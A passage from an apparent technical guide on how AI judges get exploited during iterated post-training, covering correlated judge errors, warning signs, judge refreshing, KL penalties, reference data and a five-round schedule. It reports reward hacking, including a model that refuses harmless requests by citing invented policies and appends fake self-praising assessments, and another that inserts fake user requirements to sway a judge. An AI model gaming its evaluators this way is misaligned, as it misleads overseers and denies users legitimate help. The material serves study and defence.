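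A failed test is a good reason to repair the judge, and the repair is more urgent the more often the model writes constant or irrelevant responses. In Lyu's experiments, about 4,000 samples from the starting model were enough to measure how often it did, but only after fine-tuning had made these responses fairly common.

Passing these tests is harder to interpret than failing them. Newer judges may do better, but the evidence is thin. Lyu's audit includes one judge released in 2026, Qwen3.6 35B, which accepted essentially one of the 14 test responses. An older judge, a small specialised model called xVerify, accepted each of them on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it learned to exploit any of the 14 kinds. That is encouraging for those kinds of response, but a model can also learn to write fluent, relevant answers that are subtly wrong or all alike, which these tests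 would miss. Developers who add the test responses that fooled a judge to its training data should also keep some entirely different kinds out of it. Otherwise, later passes may show only that the judge has learned to reject the kinds it was trained on.

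## Recognising when training has found outputs the judge misrates

A judge's scores can't reveal that the judge has started to overrate a model's outputs, because they rise just as they would if the outputs had improved. The usual safeguard is to have a second, stronger judge score the same outputs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over long training runs. The second judge's scores exposed the overrating with some training judges but showed no sign of it with others.

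### How the experiment worked

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 scored examples to fine-tune smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation. Some reinforcement learning then taught them mainly to keep to the required format. Every judge had instructions to treat an output as very poor if it was crafted to win a high score.

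Each judge then trained three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training method was GRPO, which Raychev and colleagues used to train judges. The model writes eight answers to an instruction, the judge scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

(its score − the mean of the eight scores) / the standard deviation of the eight scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the scores are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 9, the answer that scored 9 has an advantage of about 2.3, while the two that scored 6 have advantages of only about 0.3. A single overrated answer can therefore dominate what the model learns from an instruction.

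To avoid ties, the researchers replaced the judge's whole-number score with an average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours, during which the training judge and gpt-oss-120b both scored the model's answers to held-out instructions.

### When the second judge exposes the failure

Most of the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened with all three models and with judges of every size. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

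The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of examples did not indicate that training would find outputs they misrate. Liu and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Score from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|
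| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a rubric for each instruction | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, without distillation | 85.1 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Rises |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Rises |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet the models trained with them scored very differently. The judge with the highest agreement in the table is among those that failed. Lyu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in mathematics. A judge with a static accuracy of 97.9% led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, at 93.3%, did so in only one.

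*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence on medical and scientific questions. The training judge and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked each answer against the same list of criteria. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off.

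They also examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. All three panel members rejected 39% of these at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results on an external medical benchmark were consistent with the panel's judgments. Under the weak judge, the model's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

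A program that rewrites prompts can also exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from contract and compliance work in which an automated optimiser found that the judge favoured written explanations containing certain keywords. Filling the explanations with those words raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% in a small test suite, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

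### When the second judge shares it

The scores gpt-oss-120b gave to the models trained by the distilled 4B and 8B judges rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone watching only the two judges' scores would probably have concluded that the models had made a breakthrough.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The model had learned to refuse harmless requests, citing a usage policy it made up to fit each one. It then added text suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal. In one published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal full marks.

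The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this pattern. None of the rewrites worked, although the model's training had covered attempts to smuggle instructions into its input.

A different judge with a different task also overrated the outputs. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark described above, has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, most of which involve programming or mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama model just described and a second one, which they had trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

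| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by the pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Even the 39.1% is suspiciously high for an 8-billion-parameter model, since a much larger model from the same family scored 8.2%. A score far above what a model's size would suggest is a good reason to read its outputs.

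The pairwise-trained model still answered, but it used a different trick, adding requirements to the user's instruction that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 often treated these as the user's requirements and marked the other answer down for ignoring them. The scores above include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise-trained model scored 97.2% on hard prompts, compared with o3's 80.8%.

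The other two base models did worse on the benchmark after the same training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the base models, but they didn't test this. The most striking result therefore comes from one base model, and other models may not find such a strategy within 1,200 steps.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning to be effective. Less encouragingly, their results could also be explained by shared errors. A small judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b has probably learned its mistakes too, so both will overrate the same text. The reasoning judges trained without distillation may simply have had different flaws, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured success by gpt-oss-120b's scores. The distilled judges also needed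 enough capacity and reasoning, since gpt-oss-120b's scores fell again with a 1.7B judge or one trained on much shorter reasoning.

This also partly explains why Raychev and colleagues found reasoning judges worse to train on than answer-only judges. They trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and Liu's judges trained that way also failed.

Judges can also fail in the same way because they share instructions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model even when the training judge was strong, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Adding more judges with the same rubric would not have revealed the problem.

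### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

If two judges made their errors independently, agreement between them would be reassuring. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far real judges are from this. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. This figure describes how much the panel's average error varies, and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, 2.18 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

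More accurate judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means the second is also wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. The second judge would therefore catch only about 40% of the first's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

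Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so Arena-Hard-V2 was not an especially independent check on Liu's models, but a judge from another company might have misrated their outputs too.

The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds adds more independent evidence. But the open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time, so many of their disagreements with a frontier judge will be their own mistakes. On these pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

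These correlations come from ordinary answers, and training can make the problem worse. If a developer abandons every run that the second judge flags, the remaining failures are the ones both judges miss. Disagreement between the judges is more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong, but people still have to find out which.

A benchmark scored by an AI judge can also share the failure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model with a normal judge and another with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise. The self-praising model scored much lower on a test of instruction following (23.7% against 33.3%) but slightly higher on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge (10.5 against 8.5). This is a single pair of runs and the Arena-Hard difference is small, but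 a developer relying on that benchmark would have seen no sign of the problem.

### Warning signs and their false alarms

Every warning sign below can also have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | Possible false alarm | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score pulls away from a second judge's | Ordinary noise, or judges that use the scale differently | See whether trusted quality actually falls, and compare rankings as well as scores |
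| A sudden jump in scores | The model has learned a real skill, or somebody changed the judge or its prompt | Compare answers to the same instructions from before and after the jump |
| The same template in many answers | The task calls for a fixed format | Look for it in answers to unrelated instructions |
| More refusals | The latest instructions include more harmful requests | Track refusals on a fixed set of harmless instructions |
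| Bad answers among the highest-scored | Any selection of top scores includes some lucky errors | Read the first model's highest-scored answers in the same way |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for misrated outputs by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and tracking the gap between their scores. A constant gap, such as one judge always scoring half a point higher, can be ignored. But if one judge spreads its scores more widely, the gap can grow even when both judges rank every answer identically. As with regressional Goodhart, a growing gap is therefore weaker evidence than a fall in the stronger judge's score.

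Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that doesn't need a second judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak training judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But this check can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong training judge, the difference kept shrinking until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

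**Sudden jumps.** To measure how quickly a known flaw spreads, Wang and colleagues gave answers a bonus for one chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six, use of the feature then grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

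A long period without visible problems is poor evidence that a run is safe. Features that were often present in good answers tended to spread early, but self-praise, which was less common in good answers, took more than 450 steps to spread in both settings.

One way to investigate a jump in the judge's scores is to remove the feature that changed and have the judge score the answers again. If deleting a closing paragraph of self-praise lowers the score sharply, the judge was rewarding that paragraph. Scores should stay high without it if the answers really improved.

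Developers could use the alarm rule from experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who counted a worthless pattern as exploited when its share of outputs had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. Requiring two checks stops a single odd batch from raising the alarm. The researchers included only outputs that the judge accepted and the answer key marked wrong. Without an answer key, a developer can count templates, such as repeated opening lines, among the highest-scored outputs and have people assess a sample.

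The search for templates has to continue after the first one is found. In three runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end, so a program that counted only the first pattern would have wrongly shown a recovery.

A check that uses about 300 harmless instructions has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 5%. It would have detected the problem in the Llama model that invented usage policies, but not in the pairwise-trained model, which still answered. Counting refusals tests for one known strategy and is little help in detecting others.

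**Reading the outputs.** Reading top-scored outputs is the most general of these checks, and it is how Liu and colleagues discovered what had happened. The strategy appeared so consistently that a few outputs would have been enough. If a flaw affects only 5% of the top-scored outputs, a reader needs about 60 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

Human readers can also miss flaws less obvious than a needless refusal. In the medical and scientific runs, the most common grading error was giving full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. Readers need to see the instruction and the criteria to notice that, and they may need expert knowledge to notice a false claim. Mixing in unlabelled answers from an earlier generation also helps keep readers from finding faults in the new ones just because they expect to.

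Programs can search more outputs than people can, but they aren't reliable enough to replace human readers. Wang and colleagues gave several automated detectors the training logs from the six runs with exploited flaws. The best detector, an AI agent that compared early and late outputs, found the flaw in every run and dated it with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time each missed three of the six flaws. Other AI agents found every flaw but sometimes dated it far too early, in one case at step 158 instead of 460. All six runs contained a real flaw, so the comparison can't show how often these detectors would flag a healthy run.

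### From one long run to separate generations

Liu's results come from long single runs in which the judge stayed the same and the model changed a little after every batch. In a curation round, by contrast, the model stays fixed until the judge has made all its selections. Steps can't be converted into rounds, so step 700 doesn't correspond to any particular round.

The results still show that a fixed judge can reward a strategy that a stronger judge also misrates, even after a long period of apparently normal progress. Such a change is harder to anticipate across separate generations, because five curation rounds produce only five new models to examine, while a single run provides many checkpoints. A problem that develops over 100 or 200 steps in a continuous run could be barely visible in one generation and widespread in the next. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, the misrated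 kind grew from 18% to 62% of the output in a single round.

One advantage of curation rounds is that developers can inspect the selected answers before training on them. If retraining is exact, those answers are a sample of what the next generation will write. In the example, a developer who read 20 answers selected from the fifth generation's output, before training the sixth, would expect to find about 12 of the misrated kind. Real training isn't exact, so the developer should also read the new generation's own outputs before starting another round.

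A self-rewarding model needs a check from outside its training loop. Each generation's judge is trained from the previous judge, using that judge's choices, so the two are likely to share many errors. The new judge's approval is therefore very weak evidence that the new outputs are good.

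## Refreshing the judge and anchoring the model between rounds

Between rounds, a developer has five ways to keep the judge's errors from spreading:

- collect new trusted labels and retrain the judge on them
- go back to an earlier model
- penalise distance from a reference model during training
- mix reference data into the training set
- stop.

Only the new labels can correct the judge's errors. The other four methods limit how far existing errors spread, but they limit the effect of the judge's good decisions just as much.

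### What fresh labels can catch

Suppose trusted raters label 1,000 answers from the current generation. If a flaw appears in 0.3% of answers, there is a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one example. A rarer flaw may be missed, but a round of best-of-4 selection can at most quadruple its share. With exact retraining, a flaw that was just under 0.3% makes up at most 1.2% of the next generation. At that share, the next 1,000 labeled answers would contain about twelve examples. Without new labels, the same flaw could appear in most answers after four rounds.

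Relabelling every round therefore gives the developer several chances to catch a flaw before it becomes dominant. This argument assumes that the raters recognise the flaw, that a dozen examples are enough to teach the judge to reject it, and that training doesn't exaggerate it more than selection alone would.

### Four rounds with a relabelled judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of refresh. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold-standard judge. In each of four rounds, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold-standard judge picked the better one. The researchers trained a new judge of 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then optimised the language model against the new judge for 6,000 steps with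 PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

Overoptimisation was severe with the first judge, and the gold-standard score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances if each round restarted from the original model. The gap between the small judge's scores and the gold-standard scores also shrank from round to round.

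Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. The researchers also put the two judges' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the model had changed enough, even when the average scores were close.

They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

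| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new judge | All rounds pooled, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or the newest only | Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample was slightly better than the newest labels alone. |
| Judge to optimise against | The newest, the average score of all judges so far, their lowest score, or one judge with averaged weights | Combining the small judges brought little benefit. With larger judges, the average and lowest scores came close to the results of pooling labels. |
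| Starting model | The original, the latest, or a blend of the two | The original was the most robust. |

A judge trained only on the newest labels had no more data than the first judge but performed much better at large distances, so the gain must have come from labelling outputs closer to those the model was going to write. The judge trained on an equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest labels alone. Pooling all the labels therefore probably worked best mainly because it used more of them, 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The developer has already paid for those labels, so pooling them requires only extra training time.

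Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001. At 200 nats, it subtracted only 0.02 points from the reward, so nearly all of the effect came from refreshing the judge. Their models also moved much further from the starting model than they would in a typical curation run. Five rounds of best-of-4 selection with exact retraining cover about 6 nats, and a judge refreshed every round would need to stay accurate over only a small part of that distance.

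The conditions were also favourable because the new labels each round came from the same source that the researchers used to measure success. Human raters, by contrast, disagree with each other and may change their standards between rounds. The experiment is good evidence for refreshing a judge with trusted labels, but it provides no evidence about retraining a judge without them.

### Carrying on or starting again

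Refreshing the judge did not correct a model that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the model's answers had become too alike for further training to improve them. Blending the latest model's weights with those of its starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

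This seems to conflict with the idealised selection model, in which a corrected judge can remove a flaw quickly. If the new judge ranks flawed answers below all others, best-of-4 keeps a flawed answer only when all four candidates are flawed.

| Flawed share when the judge is corrected | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
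| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

The table suggests that the two can be reconciled because recovery is fast while the model still writes plenty of good answers and very slow once it writes hardly any. If it writes none, selection has no good answers to choose from. A developer who catches a flaw in a small minority of outputs can reasonably continue with a corrected judge, but should go back to an earlier model if the flaw is in most of them.

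A developer who goes back to an earlier model has to sample new answers from it. Reloading the original weights and training them on the latest generation's winning answers could undo damage to the weights, but the training data would still contain whatever the old judge had selected. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the restarted model wrote its own answers and learned from the new judge's scores of them.

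A full restart after three rounds of best-of-4 on 5,000 instructions requires generating and scoring 60,000 answers again. It doesn't require new labels to train the judge, since the pooled labels already cover the earlier generations. The developer still needs to check the judge again during the restart, because a different judge will lead the model to different outputs.

### Judges that learn from their own verdicts

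The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues also gives each generation a new judge, but its new labels come from the model being trained. If the judge overrates a kind of answer that makes up 1.2% of the output, about twelve of every 1,000 new labels will be for answers of that kind. Trusted labels would correct the error in those twelve cases, but the model's own labels repeat it, and training on them may make the judge more confident in its mistake.

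Self-made labels can still improve a judge in some ways. Wolf and colleagues describe earlier work in which repeated training on synthetic preferences improved a judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test set for reward models, but that work didn't study overoptimisation. To find out whether a self-trained judge stays accurate on the outputs it has selected, a developer needs trusted labels on those outputs.

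An experiment by Raychev and colleagues closely resembles a self-rewarding loop in which the judge never changes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write stories, using an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size as the judge. The writing model's gold-standard rating peaked at 476 when this judge gave answer-only verdicts, compared with 961 when the judge was a model of the same size trained on the gold standard's labels.

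The result was less clear for reasoning judges. The fine-tuned judge again gave the higher peak, but its model had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the model trained with the untrained judge. Outside labels therefore raised the peak without making the gain last. The comparison also favours the fine-tuned judges, because they were trained on labels from the same gold standard used to rate the results.

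When Liu and colleagues used an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reasoning judge, the scores it gave rose quickly during training, while those from gpt-oss-120b, their gold-standard judge, improved only slightly.

Neither experiment retrained the judge on its own verdicts, so they don't show whether self-training makes a judge better or worse over several generations. Self-training changes the judge's weights but may not refresh it. Until somebody measures the effect for the model in question, a cautious developer should count rounds from the last set of trusted labels, as if the judge had stayed the same since then.

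### Penalising distance from a reference model

Two experiments suggest that a larger β in the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation, even though it keeps the model closer to its reference.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with their largest non-reasoning judge and tried KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The model exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight. They note that Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold-standard scores.

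Raychev and colleagues varied β in online DPO with an answer-only judge. The weakest setting, 0.002, gave the highest peak rating from the gold-standard judge, 1122, while the strongest, 0.1, reached only 357. That gap means odds of about 80 to 1 in a direct comparison. Ratings didn't rise steadily as β fell, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01, but there was no sign that a high β protected quality.

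These results fit the theory because a penalty mainly controls how far the model moves along the quality curve that Gao and colleagues measured, which rises and then falls, rather than the shape of that curve. The tightly restrained story models had probably not reached their peak in a sweep that lasted about 260 steps. Liu's runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and went past theirs.

The weights that Liu and colleagues tried were also small for a judge that gives up to 9 points. A penalty larger than the possible gain in score would lower the total reward, so a weight of 0.1 would still allow a divergence of up to 9/0.1, or 90 nats. A weight of about 1.5 would be needed to guarantee that the divergence stays within 6 nats, the amount for five best-of-4 rounds.

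This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers, which can weaken the penalty as training goes on. When all eight answers score close to 9, differences of a few hundredths of a point count as much as differences of several points did earlier, but the penalty doesn't grow to match.

Raychev and colleagues also reported KL estimates of 0.06 and 0.89 at the two peaks. These come from smoothed logs, and the researchers warn that they don't establish a safe distance, so a developer shouldn't copy them as limits.

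The effect of the penalty also depends on which model is used as the reference. Suppose the judge stays fixed and the developer trains each generation to the optimum. If the reference is always the first model, every round with the same β gives the same result, so the model stops changing after one round. If the reference is the previous generation, the steps add up as they do over curation rounds, and T rounds are equivalent to a single optimisation with a penalty of β/T. For example, five rounds with β = 0.5 are equivalent to one with β = 0.1.

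A penalty measured against the previous generation limits each step but not the total distance from the first model. The same thing happened when Wolf and colleagues started from the latest model or the blend, because each new round began further from the first model. To limit the total distance, a developer needs to keep the first model as the reference or measure the distance from it separately.

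On this evidence, a KL penalty is a reasonable way to slow a run so there is time to inspect it. It's a poor substitute for new labels, and a strong penalty can greatly reduce quality while the judge is still reliable.

### Mixing in reference data

A developer can also train each generation partly on data that the judge didn't select, such as answers from the first model or a fixed set of human-written ones. If η is the share of selected outputs in the training set, exact retraining gives

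p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p_t(x) · H(x),

where p_ref is the reference distribution and H(x) is the factor by which selection raises the probability of x.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this kind of loop is stable, meaning its KL divergence from the optimal distribution remains bounded. If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average of exp(score) also stays above its starting value in every later round. Reference data therefore doesn't cancel all the benefit of selection, though, as before, that benefit is measured by the judge's score and may not reflect quality.

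A simple calculation shows how much protection reference data gives against a rare flaw. Suppose the reference data are answers from the first model. If no output has become more than C times as probable so far, then after one more round of best-of-K the limit is

(1 − η) + η · K · C.

The table below applies this to five rounds of best-of-4. The third and fourth columns assume the judge ranks outputs with a particular flaw, initially 0.1% of the total, above all others. The last column assumes an accurate judge and gives the share of outputs that would have ranked in the top tenth of the first model's answers.

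| Reference data in each round | Largest possible growth after five rounds | Flawed share after five rounds | Flawed share after many rounds | Top-tenth answers after five rounds, accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 times | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 628 times | 45% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 47.5 times | 4.5% | 46% | 52% |
| 80% | 3 times | 0.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

Adding a little reference data barely slows the flaw's growth. A mix with half reference data makes a large difference over five rounds, but only delays the problem if the run continues. To limit the growth permanently, η must be below 1/K, which for best-of-4 means more than 75% reference data. At that level, the developer gives up most of the improvement an accurate judge could have brought. The trade-off is better if the reference data are much better than the first model's answers.

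Wei and colleagues derive a threshold below which the model always converges to the same endpoint, wherever it starts. For a judge with fixed preferences, the condition is

η · 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) < 1,

where scores lie between −1 and 1 and τ measures how strongly the judge favours higher ones. With τ = 1, selected outputs may make up no more than 0.7% of the training data. The condition is stricter still if the judge's preferences drift.

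These limits are far too cautious for choosing how much reference data to use in practice. Even as τ approaches zero, so that the judge chooses almost at random, the formula requires at least 83% reference data. In the experiments, τ was 5, which would limit selected outputs to about one billionth of the training data. Yet with 10% selected outputs and 90% reference images, the image generator's output stayed close to an even mix of classes for all 20 rounds, whether the simulated users initially preferred airplanes or cats. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

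Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. Another experiment aimed to keep each of four image classes at 8% or more of the output. When evenly mixed reference images made up half of the training data, all four classes fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When these images made up 80%, the classes reached 9.7% to 11.3%. Reference images chosen to favour the four classes kept them all between 8.4% and 11.3% while making up only about a third of the training data. For a language model, this suggests including reference answers for the tasks or styles that the judge tends to filter out. The evidence comes from one run per setting, on small images.

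Reference data is also an unreliable defence against someone who deliberately manipulates the selection. Wei and colleagues summarise earlier work by Wei and Zhang as showing that malicious curation can systematically misalign a model and that real data improves robustness. But a small amount of real data can't be expected to cancel the manipulation. In the table above, when a curator always picks the flawed output, flawed outputs still make up 45% of the total after five rounds with 10% reference data.

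### A schedule for a five-round run

The following schedule is for best-of-4 selection on about 5,000 instructions per round. It uses 8,000 trusted comparisons in total, with 1,300 before each round's selection and 300 after each round's training.

| When | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | Save the first model. Have trusted raters compare 1,300 pairs of its answers. Train the judge on 1,000 and keep 300 random pairs for testing. | Evidence for the 1,000, which is the number Wolf and colleagues used. Judgement for the rest. |
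| Start of rounds 2 to 5 | Label 1,300 new pairs from the current generation and split them in the same way. Choose half of the training pairs to include answers that the old judge scored highly. | Evidence for labelling the newest outputs. Judgement for the choice of pairs. |
| After labelling | Retrain the judge from its original checkpoint on the training labels from all rounds. | Evidence from Wolf and colleagues. |
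| Before selection | Test the judge on the current 300 test pairs, and with constant and irrelevant responses. | Evidence that judges fail such tests. Judgement for the pass mark. |
| Selection | Score all candidates with the new judge, keep the best of each four, and read at least 60 of the winners. | Calculation for the number to read. Judgement for the rest. |
| Training | Replace 10% to 20% of the winners with reference answers for tasks that are losing ground. | Judgement, with weak support from image experiments. |
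| After training | Measure the KL divergence from the first model. Have raters compare the new generation with the best earlier one on 300 new instructions, without knowing which is which. | Calculation for the sample size. Judgement for the choice of comparison. |

The developer labels the current generation's answers and retrains the judge before selecting, so that each judge has been trained on answers from the model whose outputs it will rank. Its test pairs also come from that model, which avoids the problem of a judge becoming outdated as models improve.

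The comparison after training decides what happens next. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which gives three outcomes:

- **The new generation wins at least 56%.** The improvement is unlikely to be luck, and the run can continue.
- **It wins between 44% and 56%.** The developer stops and keeps the earlier generation, even if the judge's scores are still rising.
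- **It wins less than 44%.** Quality has clearly fallen. The developer discards the new generation and, if the budget allows, starts again from the first model with a judge trained on all the labels.

These cutoffs reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A generation that would win 60% of comparisons in the long run passes more than 90% of the time, but one that would win 55% passes only about 40% of the time. The rule therefore ends some runs that were still improving slowly. That seems acceptable, because the gains in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues flattened after three rounds while the risk of overoptimisation remained. A developer should expect to stop after round three or four and treat the fifth as optional.

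Two other results should stop the run before training. The first is a fall of 10 points or more in the judge's agreement with trusted raters, if retraining doesn't repair it and two human raters still agree with each other as often as before. The second is any of the warning signs described earlier, if the retrained judge still prefers the flawed answers. In either case, another round would select for an error the developer already knows about. The 10-point limit is a judgement call, since about 300 pairs can't reliably detect a much smaller fall.

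If labels are too expensive to collect every round, the developer can collect them before rounds one, three and five, which reduces the total to 5,400 comparisons. A flaw that was just too rare to notice could then grow to 4.7% of the output before the next labels are collected, compared with 1.2% if they are collected every round. If the developer collects no labels after the first set, two rounds is a sensible limit. A third round is defensible if half of each round's training data is reference data and the comparison by trusted raters still shows a clear gain.
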